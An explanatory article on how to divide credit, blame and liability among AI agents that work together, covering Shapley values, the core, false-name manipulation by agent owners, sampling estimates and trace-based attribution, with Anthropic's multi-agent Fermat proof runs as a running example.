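# Dividing credit and blame among AI agents that deliver work together

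## How AI agents share a job, and what has to be divided

When several AI agents produce one piece of work, dividing credit and blame means working out how much each agent added to its value, which of them caused any failure, and which person or firm must bear the loss. Human teams have always had the same problem. Economists have long studied how to pay people whose contributions to a joint product are hard to separate, and courts regularly hear claims in which a contractor relied on a subcontractor. The problem has come up again because companies now assign teams of AI agents to a single job, in one recent case a thousand of them.

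### Agents, lead agents and traces

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it act, such as by searching the web, running code, editing a file or sending a message. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems with many agents, describes an agent's work as a loop in which it observes the state of its task, reasons about what to do, acts through a tool, and stores the outcome in memory. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) treats agents as economic actors that take a general instruction, form a plan, and enter into transactions to carry it out.

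The principal is the person or firm that wants the work and pays for it. On a large job, the principal may deal with only one agent, the lead agent, which takes the job, assigns parts of it to other agents and merges their results. A subcontractor is an agent that does part of the job for the lead agent, whether or not the lead agent pays it.

The lead agent first has to decide how to divide the job. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes contract-first decomposition, in which the lead agent hands out a part only if someone can check the result precisely, and further divides any part that is too subjective or too costly to check. The lead agent then picks a subcontractor for each part and settles the specification and the progress reports. The rule is hard to apply to much ordinary work. For example, no test can settle whether a market analysis is good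 in the way that one can settle whether a program sorts a list correctly.

In the last step, integration, the lead agent merges the parts into one deliverable. It may copy a part word for word, rewrite it, use a number from it in a calculation, or discard it. A copied paragraph still resembles what its writer sent, but a growth rate calculated from a subcontractor's two figures resembles neither figure. A discarded draft may have helped the lead agent avoid a mistake even though none of its text appears in the deliverable.

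Anyone who wants to recover such contributions needs a trace, the step-by-step record of what each agent received, wrote and did. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, slightly simplified, a trace is a sequence

τ = ((i₀, u₀), (i₁, u₁), …, (iₙ, uₙ)),

where iₜ is the agent active at step t, uₜ is its action, and n is the last step. A full trace also holds the messages between agents, the calls to tools and the replies from outside. Even so, it gives the order of events and leaves their causes to inference: a subcontractor may have sent a figure before the lead agent wrote its conclusion, and the lead agent may still have ignored the figure. Nor can a reader take an agent's written reasoning at face value, since, as Tomašev and colleagues caution, it does not always match the model's internal state.

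### A thousand agents and one theorem

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, but the new work wrote every step in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the logic. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform where they could choose what to prove next from a shared graph of which statements depend on which others.

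Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run with 1,000 agents (one lead and 999 helpers) and without Prove2Me. The lead's instructions were to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers' were to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. Each agent had its own virtual machine and its own branch, a separate copy of the code. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work, and they submitted their proofs to a common branch, where a grader checked them. The team took 28.7 hours. Measured in tokens, the small units in which a model produces text, it wrote a third as much as the September team, and its proof was one-seventh as long.

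Counting lines would be a poor way to start ranking Anthropic's thousand agents by contribution, because the November team proved the same theorem in a seventh of the length. Abandoned work also matters, because by Anthropic's count the failed early attempts supplied about 7% of the lines in the September proof, excluding generated boilerplate. Martin notes that the November team started with 47 lemmas the September team had already proved, so some of the value came from agents outside the November team.

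Other contributions are visible only in the trace. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* is a timeline of the September run with excerpts from the agents' reasoning. On the third morning, one agent dropped its planned approach to a result because another agent had pointed out a mistake in it. On the fourth day, an agent checked another's estimate that a lemma would take a few days and found that the proof needed a theorem already estimated to take months. Agents also usually checked that a statement was true as written before others started work on it, and they caught several false ones early. An agent that checks work well may save the team days while adding very little to the proof itself.

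The Fermat runs were an easy case in one respect, because Lean rejects false steps. None survives into the finished proof, so nobody has to find out afterwards which of a thousand agents introduced an error. A client who buys a market report or a legal memo has no such checker and may discover an error only after acting on it.

### Three questions inside "who is responsible?"

At that point people ask who is responsible, and the phrase runs together three questions with separate answers.

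- Who added value? The answer assigns credit, an agent's share of the value of the result. Credit can take the form of a payment to the agent's owner, or of a training signal, a score that developers use to adjust the model.
- Who caused the failure? The answer assigns blame, an agent's share in the failure as its cause. Blame in this sense does not settle who must pay.
- Who must pay for the loss? The answer is a matter of liability, a legal duty that falls on persons and firms and not on the software they run.

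The credit for a job, the blame for its faults and the client's claim can each fall on a different party, as in this invented case. An appliance maker orders a Spanish manual from a translation company. The company's lead agent sends the text to one firm's translation agent and the technical data to another firm's conversion agent. The translation is excellent and accounts for most of the manual's value. The conversion agent gets a voltage wrong, the lead agent copies it into the manual, and customers burn out their machines. Most of the credit belongs to the translation agent and most of the blame to the conversion agent, but the appliance maker will send its claim to the translation company, the only firm it has a contract with.

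Tomašev and colleagues describe the same path for delegation chains in general. The client holds its direct contractor liable, and the contractor then tries to recover the loss from its own supplier under their separate agreement. So the translation company may get its money back, but it will probably have to show where the wrong voltage came from. A firm at the top of a chain can be liable for an error it didn't cause, and it still needs evidence of who was to blame to pass the loss down.

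If a client mixes up these questions and refuses to pay anyone for a failed job, it punishes the translator for a voltage that another agent got wrong. A developer who retrains whichever agent belongs to the firm that paid the damages may likewise retrain the wrong one.

### One owner, or many

How hard these questions are depends a great deal on who owns the agents. Anthropic ran all thousand agents in the November experiment and could inspect everything they did. According to Martin, a classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed each of the team's actions offline. When one owner runs the whole team, there is no payment to split. The owner wants to assign credit in order to train the agents, and blame in order to decide what to repair. Qi and colleagues explain why developers care about failure attribution, which means finding the agent and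 the step that caused a failure. A small error, such as an invented fact or a misrouted message, passes from agent to agent and surfaces far from its origin, and without a diagnosis developers don't know what to improve. They also find that most current systems cannot use a good diagnosis to organise the team better, so for now people often have to make the repair.

When the agents belong to separate firms that expect payment, the payment must also be divided. Yang and Zhu (2026) model this arrangement in *Internet of Agentic AI*. One organisation announces a task, and others whose agents have the missing skills join it in a temporary team. The subtasks form a graph in which the output of one feeds the next, and the final outputs merge into one result. That result earns a reward R. Member i receives a share wᵢ, and the shares add up to R. A member takes part only if wᵢ covers its effort and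 communication costs. Whenever R exceeds the total costs, many splits meet this condition. Choosing among them requires another rule, such as the Shapley value, which averages an agent's added value over all the orders in which the team could have formed.

Separate firms also see less of each other's work, partly by design. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a standard for messages between agents that Google proposed in 2025, lists "opaque execution" among its principles, meaning that agents can work together without having to share their internal thoughts, plans or tool implementations. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* gives the commercial reason, which is to protect private data and intellectual property. The buyer can then see only inputs and outputs, which Tomašev and colleagues call black-box monitoring. A single owner can also read an agent's reasoning and memory,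 which they call white-box monitoring. A contractor may also not want its client to know who its supplier is.

As a substitute, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the contractor monitor its supplier, write a summary of the supplier's performance, sign it cryptographically and pass it up to the client. But when a job fails, the contractor may itself be at fault, and the client then depends on the contractor's account of the evidence. Tomašev and colleagues also propose that a trusted third party certify the contractor's monitoring, which would help. Certification would not tell the client how hard the supplier had worked, though, and paying for effort that nobody can see is a separate problem.

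Some evidence suggests that divided ownership makes failures more common. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated environments where users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A designated team leader, together with clearly stated priorities, improved results when the agents shared a budget. The finding applies only loosely to subcontracting, because these users were sharing resources and not buying work from one another.

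Subcontracting may well go better than that. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble dealing with peers that have their own goals. A subcontractor with a narrow brief is close to a tool, unless its owner gains by cutting corners, which makes it more like a peer.

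### A report worth 90

A small example illustrates the three questions. A client orders a market report from lead agent L. L gets data from subcontractor D and analysis from subcontractor A, then merges them into a report worth 90 units of currency to the client. The coalition value, v(S), is what a subset S of the agents would have produced without the others.

| Agents at work | Coalition value |
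|---|---|
| L alone | 30 |
| L and D | 60 |
| L and A | 48 |
| L, D and A | 90 |
| Any group without L | 0 |

D and A produce nothing without L, because nobody else takes the job or merges the parts. If the client pays the full 90, the owners have to share that sum, and they already have grounds to disagree about the split. D adds 30 when it joins L alone (60 − 30) but 42 when A is already there (90 − 48). A adds 18 to L alone and 30 to L and D. Good data and good analysis make each other more useful, so 12 of the 90 appears only when both subcontractors take part. D's owner will want to credit that 12 to D, but A's owner has an equally good claim to it.

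In the failure version, D supplies a wrong market figure, L bases a recommendation on it, and the client follows the recommendation and loses 60. If one firm owns all three agents, it can read the trace from D's first search to L's last edit, and it mainly needs to know which agent to fix. If three firms own them, the client has only the finished report. L's owner has the message in which D sent the figure, but cannot see whether D misread a sound source or never consulted one.

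## The Shapley value as a rule for splitting a team's earnings

The 12 that appears only when both subcontractors take part also depends on L, so three owners can claim part of it. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, splits this 12 equally, giving each owner 4. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an advance valuation of a player's prospects in a multiplayer game. Here the players are agents, the game is a job with a fee, and the valuation is each owner's share of the fee.

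### The formula and the six orders

Write N for the full team, n for the number of agents in it, and v(S), as before, for the coalition value of a subset S. An empty team produces nothing, so v(∅) = 0. When agent i joins S, it adds v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Its Shapley value φᵢ is a weighted average of these additions:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of agents in S.

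If the agents join the team one at a time in random order, the weight on S is the probability that exactly the members of S are already there when i joins. Each agent receives the amount it adds to the team's earnings when it joins. Three agents can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | L adds | D adds | A adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, D, A | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| L, A, D | 30 | 42 | 18 |
| D, L, A | 60 | 0 | 30 |
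| D, A, L | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| A, L, D | 48 | 42 | 0 |
| A, D, L | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 58 | 19 | 13 |

So L's owner receives 58, D's 19 and A's 13. The coalition values are given in this example, but on a real job someone has to estimate them from runs.

A second calculation gives the same split and shows more clearly where each agent's share comes from. L alone produces 30. Another 30 requires L and D, 18 requires L and A, and the last 12 requires all three. The agents required for each amount share it equally. L gets 30 + 15 + 9 + 4 = 58, D gets 15 + 4 = 19, and A gets 9 + 4 = 13.

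### Four axioms and one rule

Shapley derived the formula from four requirements, or axioms. For a payment scheme they mean the following.

- Efficiency: the payments add up to v(N). The owners share the whole 90, and nobody has to put in extra money.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every group receive the same pay, whatever their owners' bargaining power.
- Dummy, or null player: an agent that adds nothing to any group receives nothing, however much computing it used.
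- Additivity: if the team does two jobs, splitting each fee separately and adding up the shares gives the same result as splitting the combined fee once.

*Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (Basteck and Huettner, 2023) restates Shapley's theorem that a rule satisfies all four axioms if and only if it is the Shapley value. The pieces in the second calculation show why. If a piece of value requires a certain set of agents, agents outside the set get none of it by the dummy axiom, those inside get equal shares by symmetry, and the shares add up to the whole piece by efficiency. Any job's coalition values are a sum of such pieces, some possibly negative, so by additivity each agent's share of the job is the sum of its shares of the pieces.

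Young's working paper *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (1982; journal version 1985) derives the same rule without additivity or the dummy axiom. It uses strong monotonicity instead, which requires that an agent's pay not fall if the amount it adds to each group rises or stays the same. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry.

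Equal shares fail Young's test. Suppose A's work gets worse, so that L and A together produce 36 instead of 48 and the full team produces 78 instead of 90. D still adds 30 when it joins L alone and 42 when it joins L and A. Equal shares would cut D's pay from 30 to 26 because A's work got worse. The Shapley value keeps D's pay at 19 and lowers A's from 13 to 7 and L's from 58 to 52.

### Leave-one-out pay, equal shares and the core

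A simpler rule would pay each agent its leave-one-out contribution, which is the full team's value minus the team's value without that agent. L would receive 90, D 42 (90 − 48) and A 30 (90 − 60). These payments total 162, but the client pays only 90. The total is too high because the rule counts shared value once for each agent needed to produce it. It counts the 12 that depends on all three agents three times, and the 30 and 18 that depend on pairs twice each.

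Scaling the payments down to fit gives L 50, D 23.33 and A 16.67, which is a workable split in this case. The method fails when agents can replace each other. If two data agents could each have supplied the same data, removing either one changes nothing, so both have a leave-one-out contribution of zero even though the team needs one of them. The Shapley value pays both because each arrives before the other in half of the orders.

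Equal shares give each owner 30. L would have produced 30 alone, so its owner gains nothing by bringing in subcontractors and has little reason to do it again.

Economists use the core to test whether any group would do better by leaving. Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, define it as the set of splits that pay out exactly the full team's value and give every smaller group at least what it could produce by itself. The Shapley split is in the core of the market-report game. L receives 58 against 30 alone, L and D together receive 77 against 60, and L and A receive 71 against 48. D and A receive 32 together and would produce nothing without L. Equal shares are also in the core, although they give L alone, and L and D together, exactly what they could produce by themselves. Giving L the whole 90 is in the core too, so the owners could still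 disagree about which split to use.

When subcontractors are interchangeable, the Shapley value can fall outside the core. Yokoo and colleagues describe a game in which agent 1 and either of two partners produce a value of 1, and adding the other partner produces nothing more. The Shapley value gives agent 1 two thirds and each partner a sixth. Agent 1 and one partner together receive 5/6 but could produce 1 alone, so they would do better to drop the other partner. The only split in the core gives agent 1 everything. A market with one lead agent and many similar subcontractors closely resembles this game.

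A rule that always picks a split from the core cannot guarantee that no member of a group loses pay when the group becomes more productive and nothing else changes. Basteck and Huettner cite this result, which Young published in 1985. The Shapley value does provide that guarantee. Owners will therefore prefer the Shapley value if they want every improvement to be safe for those who make it, or the core if they worry most about a group breaking away.

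### What "without D" means

Every figure so far assumes that nobody supplies data when D is absent. L's owner might object that L would have got the data from a default model or another firm. Suppose the default model's data would let L produce 48 alone and 72 with A, and the other firm's data would be as good as D's. Leaving aside what a replacement would charge, the split changes considerably.

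| Who supplies data when D is absent | L | D | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 58 | 19 | 13 |
| A default model | 68 | 8 | 14 |
| An equally good supplier | 75 | 0 | 15 |

D does the same work in all three cases. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) have to make this choice in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, which proposes a so far untested framework for training teams of language models with Shapley values. They replace an absent agent with a baseline, such as an agent that does nothing or a frozen reference model. To find the value of a smaller team, they propose to replay the original trace up to the absent agent's first turn and have the remaining agents write the rest again.

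Yang and colleagues state that the shares add up to the team's whole score. With a reference model as the baseline, that is true only if a team made up entirely of reference models would score zero. Otherwise the shares add up to the improvement over that team, and the owners would still have to decide who gets the remainder. A share can also be negative if an agent lowers the team's score. Negative shares are useful in training, but if shares were payments, the agent's owner would have to pay the others, and few owners would sign such a contract.

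The best reply is probably that owners can agree on the baseline before work starts. Comparing D with having no supplier measures how much the report depends on having data. Comparing D with the next-best supplier measures how much the report depends on D in particular, which is closer to what L's owner would willingly pay for. But under the second baseline, a supplier with a perfect substitute gets a share of zero, so the contract would have to cover its costs separately.

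### Agents that work in sequence

The formula averages over orders that could never happen. D cannot start before L has handed out the work, so only two of the six orders look realistic, those in which L comes first. Averaging over those two gives L 30, D 36 and A 24. But L also merges the parts at the end, and counting only the orders with L last would give it all 90. The workflow alone does not determine which of these splits is right.

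A defender of the Shapley value can answer that the joining orders are only a way to average over subsets. The coalition value of L and D is what those two would produce working in their proper sequence, regardless of the order in which they "join".

The Shapley split works as long as each subset of agents has one value. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that this is often not the case in teams of language models. The same agents can produce different results depending on who acts first, where messages go and what later agents do with them. The classical Shapley value fits their framework only if the set of agents alone determines the result, the exchange is fully observable, and no agent's work masks another's or depends on the order of steps.

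Jiang and colleagues propose starting from the trace of the job as it happened. A language model identifies the earlier statements that each valuable part of the output depends on, and the Shapley formula divides that part's value among the agents that made those statements. In one example with five agents, one finds the key evidence and another writes the answer from it, so those two split the credit. The other three, which supplied background, a rewritten prompt and a longer summary, get nothing because the answer did not need their work.

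This removes the need to imagine the team without D, but the method traces content that led to the output, so an agent that talked L out of a mistake might earn nothing. It also relies on a language model to judge what supports what, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that any job has a single correct map of support.

### Whether additivity is fair

Basteck and Huettner consider additivity technically desirable but harder to justify on normative grounds than the other axioms. Additivity prevents owners from treating several jobs as a whole. For instance, they could not agree that whoever earned least from Monday's report gets a larger share of Tuesday's.

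Young's theorem shows that the Shapley value can be derived without assuming additivity. But it assumes strong monotonicity instead, which makes an agent's pay depend only on what that agent adds. Partners who want to share good and bad luck would reject that assumption.

Basteck and Huettner replace additivity with two protections against groups that misreport. Under weak coalitional monotonicity, a group cannot raise its total pay by understating what it can produce together. Under reallocation-proofness, it cannot do so by shifting credit among its own members, provided that outsiders' contributions still look the same. For teams of three or more, the Shapley value is again the only rule that satisfies both conditions along with efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom.

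The second protection matters when the lead agent keeps the records, but it has a gap. Suppose L and D report that L alone would have produced 42 instead of 30. If they also raise the figure for L and A from 48 to 60, A still appears to add 18 to L. L's share rises by 6, D's falls by 6, and A keeps its 13. But if they leave the figure for L and A at 48, A appears to add only 6 to L. A's share drops to 11, and L and D together gain 2. Basteck and Huettner prove that for teams of three or more, equal division, which ignores contributions, is the only efficient and symmetric rule that prevents gains from this wider kind of misreport.

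### Fair shares and incentives

A fair split of earnings can be a poor incentive to do the work. Suppose good data costs D's owner 25 to produce. With L and A already at work, D adds 42, so the owners together gain 17 if D does the job. But D's share is only 19, so its owner would lose 6 and may well refuse. Leave-one-out pay of 42 would get the data produced, but the client's 90 isn't enough to pay all three agents this way. When effort is also hidden, the economist Bengt Holmström's theorem on teams shows that a rule that pays out exactly what the team earns cannot in general solve this incentive problem.

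Agents can bargain in advance instead. In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) had self-interested language-model agents negotiate transfers during a task and then redistribute the reward according to estimated contributions. In one game, an agent must give up 1 to pull a lever so that another can leave through a door and collect 10. Neither wants to pull the lever, so nothing happens. The Shapley value divides the net gain of 9 equally, so the agent that leaves transfers 5.5 to the other and each ends up with 4.5. Hua and colleagues report that their agents negotiated fair transfers in this game, where conventional negotiation had failed to settle the division.

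However, the formula for the final redistribution computes each agent's leave-one-out contribution rather than its Shapley value. It uses that contribution for every group the agent might join, so the average is the same number. In the lever game, each agent could claim 9, but there is only 9 to share in total. The experiment is better evidence for bargaining over transfers than for Shapley shares in particular.

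### One supplier under two names

The Shapley value also depends on how many agents are listed. Suppose D's owner registers it as two agents, each supplying half of the data, and each half is useless without the other. The report is the same, but the 30 that requires L and the data is split three ways instead of two, and the 12 that requires everyone is split four ways instead of three. Each half of D gets 10 + 3 = 13, so D's owner collects 26 instead of 19. L falls from 58 to 52 and A from 13 to 12. If D were registered under ten names, its owner would collect about 37, and as more names were added, the owner's total would approach 42, D's full leave-one-out contribution.

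Yokoo and colleagues found in 2005 that an agent can sometimes increase its Shapley payment by posing as several agents. In their example, two agents are both indispensable and earn 1/2 each. If one of them poses as two, there are three indispensable identities earning 1/3 each, and that agent collects 2/3. The example also proves that no rule can pay interchangeable agents equally, distribute all the value and be false-name-proof, meaning that nobody gains by using several identities. The first two conditions force these same shares, so any rule that meets both lets the agent gain.

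Companies run by people can split up too, but each new company needs registration and accounts. A second copy of an agent may need only another login, and a client that sees only inputs and outputs may not notice that two suppliers are the same software with the same owner.

A fee for each identity would help deter splitting. Burnat and Davidson (2026) calculate in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* that splitting into k names is profitable only while the total gain exceeds the fee times k − 1. In the market report, the first extra name brings D's owner 7 and each further one brings less, so a fee above 7 would stop the splitting. On a job worth a hundred times as much, the fee would have to exceed 700, and honest newcomers would have to pay it too if the platform could not tell who already had an account.

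Splitting can also reduce the owner's share. If D's owner registers two copies, each able to supply all the data, their combined share falls from 19 to 12, because L now needs only one of them. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) gives a similar result for votes. Two players have N votes each, and winning takes N + 1 votes. If one player splits into N players with one vote each, the other needs only one of those votes to win, and the splitter's combined share falls from 1/2 to 1/(N + 1).

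When agents' contributions overlap, an owner can earn more by registering complete copies of an agent. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) shows that the Shapley value allows this in games where an agent adds less the larger the group it joins. Suppose two owners each have a search agent that can find the same fact, worth 1. Each agent earns 1/2. If one owner registers a copy, the three agents earn 1/3 each and that owner collects 2/3.

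This qualifies Yang and colleagues' claim that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit under the Shapley value. The claim is right about an agent that only copies, since it would have nothing to copy if the other agent were absent. But an agent that could have done the work itself gets as much credit as the one it duplicates.

### Rules that resist false names

The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value, gives equal weight to every group an agent could join. In the search example, the owner who registers a copy collects 1/2 with or without it, and Han and colleagues find more generally that adding a single duplicate leaves the owner's total unchanged. In the market report, the Banzhaf value is 57 for L, 18 for D and 12 for A, and splitting D into two necessary halves leaves its owner with 18. However, the payments add up to 87 before the split and only 76.5 after it.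 If the owners scale them up to 90, D's owner gets 18.6 without the split and 21.2 with it, so the owner again gains by splitting. Burnat and Davidson likewise warn that scaling can change whether splitting pays.

Another option is to set pay for each part of the job instead of each agent. Yokoo and colleagues consider treating each skill as a separate player, with an agent collecting the pay for all the skills it declares. Such a contract would pay 19 for the data however many names delivered it. Owners then gain nothing from false names or from collusion, in which several agents pose as one. But an owner can gain by hiding a skill. In one of their games, an agent with two interchangeable skills earns 1/3 if it declares both and 1/2 if it declares only one.

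*Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) closes that gap by setting the proportions once, for every skill anyone might offer, and applying them to whichever skills are present. The paper also proves that such a rule has to relax the dummy axiom, so a skill that is useless to the present team can earn money because it would have been useful in a larger one.

How much protection is possible depends on the setting. *Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (2025), which models players who join pools to share rewards, finds that under Shapley sharing no large player gains by splitting at certain equilibria, and counts this as an advantage over sharing in proportion to size. *Towards Optimal Prior-Free Permissionless Rebate Mechanisms, with applications to Automated Market Makers* (2023) finds that no non-trivial rebate rule that treats participants symmetrically can withstand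 both collusion and false names in general.

Burnat and Davidson try to identify the false names by grouping contributions that appear to be copies or variants of one another and calculating shares for the groups. In tests on synthetic classification tasks, suppliers of training data who submitted duplicates and near-duplicates under several names earned 1.74 times their honest pay under the ordinary Shapley value, and 0.96 times under the grouped version. A platform could compare agents' outputs similarly, but that comparison would not catch D's owner, because the two halves of the data have nothing in common. The platform would need other evidence that the two accounts have the same owner, such as an identity check on whoever opens them.

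## Estimating each agent's contribution in practice

To find the coalition values of a real job, you have to run it again with some of the agents missing. A team of n agents has 2ⁿ coalitions, counting the empty one. The three agents behind the market report form eight, and only the four that include L need a run. Ten agents have 1,024 coalitions, twenty have about a million, and the number for Anthropic's thousand-agent team has 302 digits.

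One run per coalition is not enough, because agents given the same job twice rarely produce the same work. The scoring varies too. Jiang and colleagues had a language model score answers to medical questions three times against a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. Even at the model's least random setting, the three verdicts differed on 22% of the criteria for at least one subset of the team. If each coalition needs ten runs, dividing the fee for one market report takes 40 runs.

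### Sampling random orders

The usual shortcut is to draw a joining order at random, build up the team in that order, note how much each agent adds, and average the results over many orders. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, work out how many orders are enough. Let r be the gap between the largest and smallest amounts an agent can add. The estimate is within ε of the agent's Shapley value with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of orders m satisfies

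m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

D adds between 0 and 42, so r is 42. Estimating D's share of 19 to within 2, with 95% probability, takes 814 orders. Getting within 1 takes 3,254, because halving the error quadruples the number of orders needed. The formula allows for the worst possible spread of contributions. With D's actual figures, an average over 814 orders would typically be off by about 0.7.

The number of agents does not appear in the formula, which is why sampling helps large teams. With twenty agents and the same r, 814 orders require 16,280 coalition values instead of about a million. With ten agents, 814 orders require 8,140 values, but there are only 1,023 non-empty coalitions, so evaluating all of them takes fewer evaluations than sampling.

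Maleki and colleagues also propose sorting the orders into groups in which an agent adds similar amounts, and sampling each group separately. D adds nothing whenever it joins before L, which happens in half of all the orders, so those orders don't have to be run to estimate D's share.

More orders do not help if the coalition values themselves are wrong. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to choose the passages a language model should read, separates the two kinds of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated share is within

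B √(2 ln(2n/δ) / M) + 2ε

of the true one, where M is the number of orders, B is the most that any player can add or subtract, and ε is now the largest error in any coalition value. The first term shrinks as M grows and the second stays put. If the values for the market report could each be wrong by 3, a share could be wrong by 6 after any number of orders.

Repeating the runs averages out random variation but not systematic errors in the coalition values. If someone removes D from a finished job and reruns the rest, A no longer receives D's data and may invent figures or write about something else, which changes the analysis L reads. A team that had planned to work without D would probably have done better, so such a rerun tends to overstate what D added.

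### Reading contributions from a single trace

Jiang and colleagues' trace-based method avoids the reruns. They call the framework Semantic Cooperative Games and its four-step algorithm SLIC.

1. Take from the rubric the parts of the deliverable that earn points, and the points for each.
2. Have a language model trace each part back through the messages. For each statement, the model decides whether the agent introduced it, passed it on or derived it from earlier statements. It then does the same for the earlier statements until it reaches ones with no source. Each step belongs to the agent that made it.
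3. List the sets of agents whose steps are enough to produce the part, and drop any set that contains a smaller one on the list.
4. Divide the part's points among the agents in the remaining sets with the Shapley formula.

Suppose the client scores four parts of the market report. D sent the market-size figures to both L and A, and A repeated them in its analysis. L could have taken the figures from D's message or from A's, so the trace contains two routes to the market-size part.

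| Scored part | Points | Sets that are enough | Sets kept | L | D | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of the market | 30 | {L} | {L} | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Market size | 30 | {L, D}, {L, D, A} | {L, D} | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Competitors | 18 | {L, A} | {L, A} | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Forecast | 12 | {L, D, A} | {L, D, A} | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 90 | | | 58 | 19 | 13 |

A gets no credit for repeating D's figures. The totals match the Shapley split because the four parts correspond to the four pieces of value in the original example.

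The division is less obvious when either of two sets would have been enough. In a medical example from Jiang and colleagues, one agent extracts the symptoms from a patient's record and a second infers a heart attack from them, while a third reaches the same diagnosis straight from the record. The diagnosis is worth 10 points. The calculation assigns 10 to the pair and 10 to the third agent, then subtracts 10 from all three together because it has counted the diagnosis twice. Each member of the pair gets 5 − 3⅓ = 1⅔, and the third agent gets 10 − 3⅓ = 6⅔. In general, agent i's share is

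Σₒ ω(o) Σ c(T) / |T|,

where ω(o) is the number of points for part o, the inner sum runs over the sets T that include i, and c(T) is the coefficient of T for that part (here 1, 1 and −1).

The trace records only what happened, so SLIC must treat anything D supplied as if it would have been missing without D. This gives D a credit of 19. D's credit would be 8 if a default model could have supplied the data, but SLIC cannot produce that figure because the default model never appears in the trace.

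#### How close SLIC comes to the exact shares

Jiang and colleagues prove that SLIC's shares equal the classical Shapley values under the conditions in the previous section: one value per set of agents, a fully visible exchange, and no masking or order effects. To test this, they built a workflow that meets those conditions. Three agents independently answered separate parts of 50 medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with scoring rubrics, and a final step combined their answers. They computed the exact Shapley values by scoring all seven non-empty subsets of the team. The rank correlation in the table is 1 when a method ranks the agents exactly as the Shapley values do, and about 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

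| Method | API calls per question | Rank correlation | Total error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven subsets | 95.9 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 54.8 | 0.575 | 15.08 |
| Asking a model for the shares | 13.7 | 0.479 | 12.90 |
| SLIC | 13.7 | 0.814 | 6.61 |

SLIC cut API calls (requests to a language model) by 85.7% because it used one pass instead of seven. The saving grows with the size of the team and was 93.3% with four agents, but the rank correlation then fell to 0.665. The main test also left out the criteria on which repeated scoring disagreed. The 0.814 therefore comes from favourable conditions, and a job in which L rewrites what D and A send would probably be harder.

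#### Whether the model can tell what supports what

Everything after step 2 is arithmetic, so SLIC's accuracy depends on the language model's map of which statement came from which. Jiang and colleagues checked 160 of these links by having the same agent rewrite its message with and without the supposed source. The later statement appeared in 96% of the rewrites with the source and 2% of those without it, and by their criteria 149 of the 160 links held up. This is good evidence that most of the links the model finds are real, but it does not measure how many the model misses.

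They also gave the same 200 traces to four other models. The rankings of the agents stayed similar, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 with the original model's ranking, but the sizes of the shares changed more. The rankings are probably consistent enough for deciding which agent to improve, but owners dividing a fee would want to agree beforehand on which model to use.

Some of the errors would be hard to defend to an owner. In one case, two agents identified leishmaniasis, a skin disease, from a patient's ulcers. The 7-point criterion asked for an answer saying the ulcers "may indicate" the disease. One agent wrote that the ulcers should raise strong suspicion of it, and the other stated it as the diagnosis. Each should have received 3.5 points, but SLIC gave all 7 to the more cautious agent.

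#### Small contributions and large failures

If an agent contributes a lot, its errors should noticeably harm the result. Jiang and colleagues tested this by planting false statements in the work of one agent at a time, in four workflows that ranged from summarising meetings to applying legal rules. Errors planted in the work of the agents with the highest SLIC scores usually did the most damage. The average rank correlation was 0.87 for medium and strong errors and 0.61 for weak ones, which often left the score unchanged.

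The pattern did not hold in two other workflows: a chain of five agents, and a group of specialists who sent their work to a final agent that only merged and formatted it. The agents at the end had low scores because they added no new content, but they could overwrite everything the others had done, and the team's result dropped sharply when the researchers deliberately disrupted them.

A developer who used contribution scores to decide which agents to check would therefore not check the formatting agent, which could be a serious mistake. For the same reason, an agent's share of the credit is a poor measure of its share of the blame.

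### Agents that negotiate their own shares

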